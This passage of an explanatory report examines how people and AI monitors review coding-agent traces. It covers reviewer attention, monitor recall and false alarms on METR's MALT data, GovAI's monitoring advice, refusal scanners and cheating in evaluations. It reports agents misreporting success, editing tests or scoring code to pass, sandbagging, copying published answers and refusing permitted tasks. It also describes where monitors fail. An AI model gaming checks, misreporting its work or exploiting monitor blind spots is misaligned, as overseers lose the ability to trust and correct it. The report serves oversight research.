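The researchers also gave a language model each report on its own and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading a file or running a command. Its lists scored an average of 0.20 against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match. The score is often a poor guide to what a person would work out. No people took the test, and the researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken. An experienced developer would make those guesses, and many would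 be right.

Agents often departed from their stated plans. On average, 28% of the planned steps had no matching kind of action in the log. These departures did not predict whether a developer would later correct the code, so a change of plan is not a sign of bad work. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. A reviewer who checks the report against the plan could therefore find that they match in the very sessions where the agent did something else.

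That result warrants some caution because the comparison used only six broad kinds of action, and each report had only four claims to compare. The measures also overlap, because a log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly. The relationship remained almost as strong when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the length of the records, but they did not control for the variety of actions in the log.

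Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had never run any. In another it reported sending its changes to a shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command. A person checked 99 claims and found support for 36. The researchers drew this sample from claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the result is not a general error rate. They also compared each session's whole log with only its last message, though the developer may have read earlier messages.

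A reviewer can catch some false claims by looking for the tool call that confirms each reported result. If the agent reports that the tests passed, the trace should contain a test run with that outcome. The billing agent's report would pass this check, however, because the agent's last test run did succeed.

### Agreement between careful readers

The experiments on errors had answer keys. In ordinary trace review there usually isn't one, so researchers compare the verdicts of independent readers. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

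kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. The 99 claims provide an example, because a language model had judged them too:

1. The person found 36 claims supported, and the model found 66 supported.
2. They gave the same verdict on 55 of the 99, or 55.6%.
3. By chance, they would both say "supported" for 24.2% of claims and "unsupported" for 21.2%, which makes 45.5%.
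4. Kappa is (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455), or about 0.19.

The model and the person agreed on only 56% of claims, when chance alone would produce 45%. Most of the disagreements were over 37 claims that the model accepted and the person rejected. For this reason, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's count of unsupported claims.

The wording of the labels also affects agreement. When the researchers first allowed "partial" as a third verdict, 77% of the judgements were "partial", so the labels were of little use. Forcing a choice between "supported" and "unsupported" produced clearer data but may have hidden real doubt. In the study of hidden coding errors, a second researcher independently labelled about a quarter of the participants' messages and tests. The two agreed on 75% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.63, and settled the rest by discussion.

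People can agree more closely if they work out the definitions together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied about 150 traces from multi-agent systems and developed MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure. Annotators labelled the same traces separately, discussed their differences, revised the definitions and reached a kappa of 0.88. A new reviewer who had the list but had not taken part in those discussions would probably agree with them less often.

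The amount of detail annotators must record also matters. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) marked 841 errors in 148 traces, almost six per trace. Annotators had to locate and classify each error, which is much more work than deciding whether a trace contains any error and gives them more to disagree about.

Assigning blame is even harder. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent and the step responsible for each failure in a dataset named Who&When. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the billing trace, that is the failed attempt to fix the rounding in step 4, because a correct fix would have made the later edit unnecessary. A reviewer looking for cheating would instead choose step 6, where the agent changes the test. Both choices are defensible,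 so a team has to decide which question it is asking before it measures agreement.

Some tasks have no single right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted to handle this differently. The person who set the task would have had to choose, because more careful reading would not have settled which calculation was correct.

### Long sessions and rare problems

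Someone who reviews traces all day may become less alert. Psychologists have studied this problem in other monitoring tasks since the 1940s. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They began to miss more of these longer jumps after about half an hour.

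People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

No published experiment seems to have tested either effect on people reading long agent traces. The effects might be weaker there, since reviewers can set their own pace and go back to check something. But they might be stronger, because a trace takes much longer to search than a picture and the fault may look like normal work.

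If reviewers miss more bad runs when bad runs are rare, that is another reason to avoid monitors that raise many false alarms. In the previous section's example, fewer than 2% of the sensitive monitor's flags were correct, compared with 38% of the strict monitor's, so reviewers might overlook a larger share of the bad runs in the sensitive monitor's queue.

Planting known bad traces can help measure the miss rate, but planting too many could distort it. If reviewers expect a planted case in every batch, they may read more carefully than usual, and the team will underestimate how much reviewers miss in normal work.

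The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to a test of fading attention. In some tasks the agent's code visibly failed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task containing the error came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. A failure may make people suspicious only briefly, until the next success reassures them. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Over all the tasks, participants fixed about 40% of hidden errors whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

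### Time, attention and expertise

A reviewer could miss the edited test in the billing trace by running out of time before reaching it, by scrolling past it, or by seeing it and taking it for a normal update. To find out which problem it has, a team can give some missed cases back to the same reviewer, first with more time and then with the relevant step marked. If the reviewer finds the problem in the first repeat, they just needed more time. If they find it only after the step is marked, they had overlooked it. A reviewer who still sees nothing wrong probably lacks the knowledge to recognize the problem.

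A shortage of time is the easiest problem to deal with. The team can hire more reviewers, read fewer traces more closely, or use a display that leads people to the right passage. The new display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study cut the average time to reject a wrong answer by only about 40 seconds, or 15%, and its users were also more confident in wrong answers. A link to the original evidence is therefore safer than a tick or a verdict, because the reader still has to judge the evidence.

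Giving reviewers more time may do little to improve their attention. Participants chose when to stop, and they spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed a hidden coding error, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they noticed it. Some of the difference is the time it takes to fix an error, but participants who missed one still needed a reason to keep looking. A specific question, such as whether the total subtracts refunds, gives reviewers something to test. Quick feedback on planted cases might also help, given how much participants improved after seeing their results. Shorter sessions are a sensible precaution too, though nobody has measured how long a person can review traces before performance drops.

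More time or a marked passage won't help much if the reviewer doesn't understand the work. In five cases, participants had evidence of the coding error on the screen and did not recognise it. A team can send traces to people who know the relevant system, or ask them for a second opinion. Specialists won't catch everything, since even the advanced programmers left 43% of the hidden errors unfixed. Their time is expensive, so a general reviewer will often have to decide which traces to pass on. The team should base that decision on the subject of the trace, for example by sending every change to the billing code to someone who knows it. Relying on reviewers to say when they are unsure would miss many cases, because most people who overlooked an error were confident that the code was right.

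## Tests of AI models as first reviewers

Like human reviewers, monitors miss bad runs and raise false alarms. Several research groups have measured how often monitors make these errors on traces that people had already labelled.

### How a test works

Testers collect traces and have people label each one as bad or harmless. The AI monitor reads the traces without the labels and gives each a score, such as a suspicion of cheating from 0 to 10. The testers choose a threshold, and traces that score at or above it are flagged.

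In a hypothetical test, a monitor scores three bad traces 9, 7 and 2, and four harmless traces 8, 3, 1 and 0.

| Threshold | Bad traces flagged | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 12 pairs of one bad and one harmless trace, and the bad trace scores higher in 9 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect monitor would have an AUC of 1, and random scoring would give about 0.5.

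Two monitors with the same AUC can perform very differently in practice. For example, monitor A might score 90% of the bad traces above every harmless one, but score the other 10% no differently from harmless traces. Monitor B might score every bad trace above 95% of the harmless ones but below the other 5%. Both would have an AUC of 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 1%, A would catch about 90% of the bad traces and B would catch none. At 5%, B would catch all of them and A about 90%. A team should therefore compare monitors by their recall at the false-positive rate it can handle.

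### METR's labelled traces

METR had begun using monitors in its own evaluations but had no reliable labels to check them against. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 traces from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

| Type of trace | Number |
|---|---|
| Unprompted: bypassed or ignored the task's rules | 103 |
| Unprompted: gave up with ample resources left | 32 |
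| Unprompted: reasoned about what kind of task it was | 15 |
| Unprompted: other, such as hard-coded answers | 34 |
| Prompted: sabotage, refusals and similar behaviour | 1,505 |
| Harmless, confirmed by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 |

Some traces have more than one label. METR found the natural cases of reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and having models classify traces. A person then reviewed every case. The same search found almost nothing resembling sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Some agents gave up early, but that can have an innocent cause.

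METR therefore had to create artificial examples of sandbagging. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make deliberate mistakes, imitate a weaker model or find excuses to refuse, and not to reveal this in its code or answers. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instructions, which would have made the cases too easy to spot. METR had another model edit these passages, for example changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". The same model edited the reasoning from all the other runs, so that signs of editing would not identify the sandbagging runs. Staff checked about a hundred runs and found no wrong edits, which by the rule of three allows an error rate of up to 3%.

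METR estimates that about 6% of the unreviewed traces, or nearly 500, have the wrong label. If testers used all the unreviewed traces as harmless examples, a perfect monitor would flag the mislabeled ones and appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR tested its monitors only on traces that people had reviewed.

Each monitor read a trace in chunks, with the first five messages repeated at the start of every chunk for context. It returned a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. GPT-5 did best overall, and the top results were:

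| | AUC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 87% |
| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 78% |

METR chose 5% because its researchers had time to check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. The scores are now mainly a baseline for newer models. They were imprecise even in 2025 because they were based on only around 100 cases of reward hacking. With that many cases, a recall of 87% means about 13 misses, and chance alone could move the figure by six or seven percentage points either way.

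Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference to how well it detected reward hacking, probably because the cheating usually appears in the code. This comparison is weak, however, because few of those runs had visible reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made the monitor worse at detecting sandbagging, since an intention to fail may leave no other sign. Making the reasoning shorter, vaguer or multilingual had little effect on the detection of either behavior.

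Some of the cases that monitors missed were surprisingly obvious. In one run, an agent was supposed to speed up a program. Instead, it altered the scoring software's clock so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave this run a score of 0 and described the work as valid optimisation. During its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also used other means to find a few obvious cases that its monitors had not flagged.

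Monitors may have lower recall in real use than on MALT. METR could include only the reward hacking it had found, and cheating that produces a strange score or the word "hack" is probably easier for a monitor to find too. The prompted sandbagging was also often obvious. METR warns that a good result on MALT is not enough to show that a monitor would detect real risks.

### A rerun with newer models

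A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every model caught a run in which OpenAI's o3, while writing software to solve programming problems, edited a function it shared with the scoring program so that every answer would pass. The monitors missed some less clear-cut cases.

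The higher recall for reward hacking is weak evidence that monitors have improved. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the rerun, reports a recall of about 98% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor in 2025, when the top recall was 87%. If both figures are right, much of the gain came from something other than a newer model. The rerun may have used a different set of traces, since METR has published only 7,179 of them, and small changes in the prompt or settings could also have affected recall.

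Recall for sandbagging hardly changed, ranging from 71% to 81% according to OpenTools. Better models may not help much if the trace lacks the evidence. An agent that imitates a weaker one leaves a record of ordinary mistakes, and METR suggests comparing its results across many tasks to look for suspicious patterns. The prompt, which Hall and Thompson kept close to METR's original, could also be limiting the newer models.

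Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the original for a fair comparison. In everyday use, a team has to record a refusal as an unread trace, because the trace would look clean if software turned the missing score into a zero. Refusals might also be more common for the worst traces, which contain the most alarming material.

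MALT's traces come from test tasks, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset, which contains risky actions that agents took for real users. According to OpenTools, the monitors raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 bad traces they catch. If that ratio assumes a 5% false-positive rate, 3% to 4% of the traces must have been bad.

The share of bad runs varies widely between agents. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in tests by the company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If a monitor caught 98% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about 14% of its flags on the GPT model would be correct, compared with 97% on the Gemini model. A reviewer used to one agent's flags could easily misjudge the other's.

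### Why a 5% false-positive rate may not hold in use

MALT's 1,014 confirmed harmless traces are enough to measure a 5% false-positive rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. But the result applies only to similar traces, and a company's own agents may do many harmless things that the test doesn't include.

METR compared misbehaving runs with entirely benign ones, but everyday agents also make honest mistakes that can look like cheating. Kezendirane (2026) built a test for this problem in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. An agent had to match orders with delivery records and could see a score for how many it had completed. It could raise the score dishonestly by dropping unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence. To label a run, Kezendirane replayed it, undid the suspected cheating and checked whether the score fell.

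Sixty runs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, contained 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. The monitors received either a list of the two known cheats or a definition of cheating as any action that raises the score without real progress.

| Monitor and instructions | Cheating flagged | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, list | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, definition | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
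| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, list | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, definition | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Rewriting the small monitor's instructions reduced its false alarms but made it miss more cheating. The more capable Gemini model did better, with one false alarm in 35, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 15%. Honest failure explains only part of the small monitor's problem. In a larger follow-up with a different agent, the monitor flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes when it had the list.

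A threshold doesn't carry over from one monitor to another either. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 5,000 labelled examples from six datasets. At the same threshold of 50 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the harmless examples and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. A team that switches to a cheaper monitor therefore has to set the threshold again. It may also have to switch unexpectedly, as Grok 4.1 Fast disappeared from the commercial service the researchers were using before they had finished testing it.

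The format of the trace also matters, and the best format depends on the monitor. Quan and colleagues found that removing the agent's reasoning raised the AUC of one small Qwen model from 0.78 to 0.85 but lowered that of a stronger Qwen model from 0.98 to 0.95. They also tested monitors on only the suspicious excerpts that a model had picked out of the trace. The stronger Qwen model scored 0.96 with its own excerpts and 0.88 with excerpts chosen by GPT-5 Nano. Having a cheap model shorten the trace first can therefore cancel out much of the benefit of an expensive monitor.

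AI reviewers also have difficulty with long traces. The four strongest models that completed all six datasets were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which contain multi-step tool use, than on the other four datasets. Their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. MALT and TRACE also differ from the other datasets in subject and labelling, so length may not be the cause. Quan and colleagues left out anything over 32,000 tokens, a length that a person could read in under two hours, so their results don't cover the far longer traces that most need a monitor. Kezendirane cites an experiment by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

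Long traces can also produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a trace in 20 chunks, wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and flags the whole trace if it flags any chunk. If the errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of harmless traces. A threshold that worked for short traces would therefore send reviewers too many harmless long ones.

A team can quickly notice a rise in false positives without new labels. When bad runs are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the share of traces flagged is close to the false-positive rate. A drop in recall would not show up in that share. If a monitor flagged 5% of traces in testing and flags 12% in its first week of use, the team can raise the threshold, but perhaps not precisely, because METR found that monitors mostly gave scores of 0 or 10. If 3% of harmless traces score 10, no threshold can bring the false-positive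 rate down to 1%.

### Using a monitor to estimate how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that current monitors are unsuitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Catching nearly every case is a high standard. Experiments with human reviewers suggest that a monitor that finds 80% of the bad runs may do better than a person would, though those experiments involved different kinds of error.

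Whether the advice on estimating rates is right depends on how rare the behaviour is. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the share of traces that a monitor flags is

flagged share = rb + f(1 − b)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the base rate:

b = (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose that 2% of sessions are bad. This is about the rate that Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reported for severe cases of each of two behaviours, monitor evasion and misrepresented success, in 8,600 real coding sessions. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 6.5% of the sessions, over three times the true rate. The formula corrects this, but only if the team knows the false-positive rate accurately:

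| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimate if 6.5% are flagged | Estimate if 20% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.3% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| 6% | 0.7% | 18.9% |

An error of one percentage point barely affects the estimate for a common behaviour, but it changes the estimate for the rare one by a factor of up to three. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore sound for common misbehaviour, but estimating the rate of a rare kind requires either a much lower false-positive rate or people to label a random sample of the team's own traces.

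Comparisons over time need the same care. If the flagged share rises from 6.5% to 8% after an update to the agent, misbehaviour may have doubled, or the new version may write traces that cause more false alarms. A monitor also can't measure a behaviour it always misses, and the formula's result doesn't show when that happens.

### Correct flags with false explanations

Kezendirane found that, in 25 scripted runs, the agent added extra orders to the list and completed them. This raised the share of completed orders while the required ones stayed unfinished. None of the monitors' instructions mentioned this trick, but the broader definition of cheating covered it.

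Gemini gave the 25 runs low scores and flagged none of them, whatever its instructions. But it mentioned the extra work in 82 of its 100 explanations, so a team could search the explanations as well as sort by score. A search for work outside the task would have found most of these runs.

By contrast, the small Llama monitor flagged all 25 cheating runs and none of the 25 honest ones when given the list of known cheats and the full log, but every explanation falsely claimed that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer who looked for a removal would find none and might dismiss a correct flag. All 25 cheating runs followed one script, so these results may not apply to other unfamiliar tricks.

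Some newer tests also require a monitor to point to the evidence. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, in which a monitor reads an AI research agent's trace and must list the exact commands that constitute cheating. This suits trace review better, because a reviewer needs to know where to look. But it would still miss some false explanations: the Llama monitor cited the correct step in all 25 runs but still misdescribed it.

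### Errors that monitor and agent share

In the billing trace, the agent changed a test to expect $3.51 instead of $3.50. A monitor that made the same arithmetic mistake would treat this as a sensible correction. Shared mistakes are most likely when the monitor and the agent are the same model or come from the same developer, since they may have learned from similar data. Even a monitor that gets the facts right might be lenient towards a model like itself.

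Some evidence supports the idea that AI reviewers are lenient. Quan and colleagues cite research on self-enhancement bias, a tendency of models to favour their own output, but that research used ratings of chatbot answers, whose quality is partly a matter of taste. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to help investigate OpenAI's agents, METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose trace it was reading. Sol may have been favouring a related model, or it might do the same with any agent.

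MALT contains a similar puzzle. Monitors based on Claude did rather poorly, and the prompted sandbagging runs all came from a Claude model. METR suspects these monitors did poorly because it used one prompt for every monitor and made little effort to adapt it. METR also told the monitors which model had produced a trace, but this didn't change how well they detected sandbagging. That is evidence against favouritism based on a model's name, though a monitor could still respond to a familiar writing style.

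Kezendirane's small monitor was the same Llama model as the agent it judged. With one set of instructions, it was hardly lenient, flagging 20 of 35 honest failures. With the other set, it missed ten of the 14 cheating attempts, and Gemini caught five of those ten. Gemini was also much better at the underlying task, completing nine of ten ordinary runs while the Llama model completed two, so its advantage as a monitor may have nothing to do with coming from another developer.

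Hall and Thompson have started to study self-preference but have not settled the question. A fair test would have monitors from two developers judge agents from both, with each monitor's threshold set to give the same false-positive rate. A Claude monitor might catch 70% of the cheating by Claude agents and 85% of the cheating by GPT agents. If a GPT monitor shows the same gap, the likely explanation is that Claude's cheating is harder to spot. If the GPT monitor instead catches more of the cheating by Claude agents than by GPT agents, favouritism becomes more plausible.

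Until there is better evidence, using monitors from two developers is a reasonable precaution, but its value depends on how much their errors overlap. If each monitor misses 20% of bad runs and the misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. The second monitor catches nothing new if it misses the same runs as the first. It also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless traces and these errors are unrelated, together they flag almost 10%. Even very different methods can miss the same problem. In Kezendirane's test, Gemini and the two fixed rules together caught all 14 attempts at the known cheats, but neither flagged the runs with extra orders.

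### Testing the people along with the monitor

A company's chance of catching a harmful run depends on more than its monitor's recall. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, examines how AI companies review, after the fact, the traces of agents they use for their own work, such as safety research and model training. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published information about this process.

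Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are traces constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI argues that the companies' published results are not enough for an outsider to judge the whole process. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged trace before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every trace that employees had independently flagged. This would be strong evidence if the employees had found a random sample of the harmful traces, but they may have noticed only the obvious ones.

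An invented example shows how the losses add up. Suppose an agent carries out 100 attacks:

1. The company monitors 90% of its agents' output, so monitors read 90 of the attacks.
2. The monitors flag 80% of those, leaving 72.
3. An automatic filter keeps 90% of the flagged attacks, so about 65 reach a person.
4. Reviewers recognise 60% of them as serious, and escalate 39.

The company could truthfully report a monitor with 80% recall while missing 61 of the 100 attacks. Improving the monitor to 95% would raise the number caught from 39 to only 46. Keeping the monitor at 80% and improving the reviewers from 60% to 80% would raise it to 52.

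GovAI recommends that companies:

- report the share of output that they monitor for each type of deployment
- report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- report the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate
- report the time between an attack and its detection
- make the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they might face

Measuring escalation takes a fair number of attacks. If reviewers escalate 30 of 50 attacks, the estimated escalation rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The reviewers also need to work under normal conditions, with the usual number of false alarms. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares the task with computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

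People can also find things that the software misses. In an Anthropic audit that included three saboteur models, the automated auditor alone exposed only one. Neither its report nor the overall figures exposed the other two, but a person found signs of both by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

Making the attacks realistic is the hardest recommendation to follow, because nobody has a collection of real attacks by misaligned agents to copy. Kezendirane cites research in which monitors trained on cheating that researchers had prompted often failed to catch cheating that arose during a model's training. A company could test several kinds of attack, including some written by people who know how the monitor works, and report each kind separately, because an average might hide a low result on one of them.

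## What evaluators found by searching whole sets of traces

Evaluators often look for a specific behaviour, such as an agent refusing a task or looking up the answer, and can check every trace for it with keyword searches, simple counts or a language model. Some of these searches have changed how evaluators interpret their own test scores.

### Refusals in 6,390 cybersecurity traces

UK AISI searched 6,390 traces from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to get past a system's defences and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI labelled one developer's models A1 to A4 and the other's B1 to B5. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

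AISI wanted to know whether the failures reflected a lack of skill. Its researchers first read some failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noted anything that suggested a fault in the test. They then counted the messages and tool calls in the traces and measured message lengths. Finally, they searched for keywords and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, look for statements such as claims that the task was impossible.

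The counts led the evaluators to the most serious fault. About 30% of B4's traces were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in those traces were versions of an apology for being unable to comply. B4 usually typed the apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times across 710 attempts. It could submit any number of wrong flags, so it could keep refusing until it ran out of tokens.

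The searches also found problems with other models:

| Models | Finding |
|---|---|
| B5 | 10% of traces contained a standard refusal, and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy |
| B1, B2, B3 | Fewer than 75% of messages included a tool call, although the instructions asked for one every time |
| A1, B2, B3 | On tasks that no model solved, messages grew longer, and long messages tended to come without tool calls |

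In one of its long messages, A1 addressed the reader as "My dearest friend" and said it could not complete the task. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, reports the 10% and the policy warnings for two different agents and leaves out B4's 30%, so the full case study is the safer source.

The language-model scans are weaker evidence than the counts. GPT-4.1 did not see the agents' hidden reasoning, and it read one message at a time because this gave more reliable results than reading a whole trace. The researchers spot-checked its positive and negative answers but did not calculate an error rate. They also scanned only some of the traces. Checking 90 failed attempts for ten statements cost about £300, so checking all 6,390 traces would have cost up to about £21,000.

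The choice of measure also affected the findings. The GPT-4.1 scans found almost nothing in B5, although the keyword search found refusals in a tenth of its traces. One likely reason is that the scans measured the share of messages that contained a statement, which a single refusal among hundreds of messages barely changes. The share of traces matters more for interpreting a test score, because one refusal can be enough to end a serious attempt.

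AISI could not tell whether B4 could have solved the tasks it refused. B4's true ability may be much higher than its score, but the study did not include a rerun without the refusals, so the size of the error is unknown. The scores of B1 to B3 may also be too low, because whenever one of these agents failed to call a tool, the software sent an automatic prompt to continue, and these prompts took up space in the agent's limited working memory.

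### A refusal scanner from start to finish

UK AISI later built Inspect Scout, free software for searching traces, with the company Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is in a test, and for attempts to use missing tools. Dubois and colleagues explain how to build a new scanner, using refusals as their example:

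1. **Set the purpose.** Agents had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The researchers wanted to know whether the test was at fault.
2. **Prepare the data.** They removed empty and incomplete runs, checked that every model had the same number of runs on each test, and built a database of 1,247 traces from four models.
3. **Read a sample.** In low-scoring runs, some agents declined key steps or stopped halfway.
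4. **Define the behaviour.** The researchers narrowed their question to whether agents had refused, either openly or by avoiding the task.
5. **Write the scanner.** Because keywords missed some refusals, they defined four categories for a language model to apply: no refusal, partial, indirect and critical. The scanner read whole traces, because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. They tried it on 10 traces, then on 20.
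6. **Test it against human labels.** A researcher labelled about a quarter of the data. The scanner chose the same one of the four categories for 99.0% of the labelled traces. On the simpler question of whether there was any refusal, its F1 score was 0.998.
7. **Run it and use the results.** The researchers counted refusals by model. They could then rerun the tasks that agents had refused, or test whether some tasks provoke more refusals than others.

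An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.998 means that both are at least 99.6%. But the scanner's definition of an indirect refusal was still incomplete. When the researchers checked its output, they noticed agents that had abandoned a task after claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They added this behavior to the definition and ran the scanner again. If human labelers use the same definition as a scanner, testing against their labels shows whether the scanner applies the definition correctly, but not whether the definition is a good one.

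The wider definition is open to dispute. An agent that works hard, runs out of ideas and wrongly concludes that the task is impossible could now count as refusing. An evaluator measuring what the agent can do might prefer to call this an ordinary failure.

The accuracy figures are too unreliable to quote as a benchmark for refusal scanners. Dubois and colleagues describe 400 runs on 40 tasks in one place and 1,247 traces from 15 tasks in another. A quarter of 1,247 is about 312, yet they tested the scanner on 400 samples. They also say that the scanner used GPT-5 and, in the next sentence, that it used Sonnet 4. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so a scanner for a subtler behaviour would probably do worse.

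### Cheating in the US government's tests

Cheating makes an agent look more capable than it is, the opposite of what refusals do. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (late 2025) describes what CAISI learned about cheating in agent tests, including its own. Agents that can run code or use the internet have many ways to reach a correct answer without the skill the test is meant to measure.

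On Cybench, CAISI found four solutions that came from flags or walkthroughs published online, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag it contained. CAISI found no such cases among nine other models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. It also found agents looking up code during SWE-bench Verified tasks, which are real bugs that the projects' developers have already fixed. Kirgis and colleagues credit Hamin and Edelman with finding two other kinds of cheating by agents, hard-coding answers and exploiting bugs in the scoring.

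The Cybench counts can't be compared across models as rates, because CAISI ran different numbers of attempts with different models. If GPT-5's three cases were on three different tasks, they could have raised the share of tasks it solved at least once by as much as 7.5 percentage points. Finding no cases for other models is weak evidence that they didn't cheat. With one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, finding none would only exclude a cheating rate above about 7.5% (by the rule of three), even if the search missed nothing.

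With so few hits, a person can open every one. Dubois, Hamin and colleagues recommend two stages for rare behaviour like this. First, a broad scanner flags, for example, every run that used the internet. People then review the flagged runs to separate cheating from legitimate use.

Newer models may need a closer search. CyberScoop reported on a 2026 UK AISI study of cheating in capture-the-flag tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Every model tried to cheat. This study and CAISI's Cybench figures do not show a trend, because the study counted attempts while CAISI's figures cover successful solutions. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their reasoning often did not mention it. A scanner that reads only an agent's reasoning or final report would therefore miss many cases, so it needs to check the agent's commands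 as well.

### The case for analysing the traces behind every score

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate an agent credibly without analysing its traces. People infer from a benchmark score that an agent has a skill, will carry it over to real work, and can be trusted to do that work safely. Each of these inferences can be wrong even when the scoring software works as designed.

Their main evidence comes from τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. It has to look up bookings, make changes and follow the airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the tasks:

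- In nine tasks, the expected answer conflicted with the policy the agent had received.
- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading contained an error.

The score was the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts, so an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would score only 33% (0.8^5). Across 13 models, the average score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without faults. These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, which is plausible if those tasks penalised correct behaviour.

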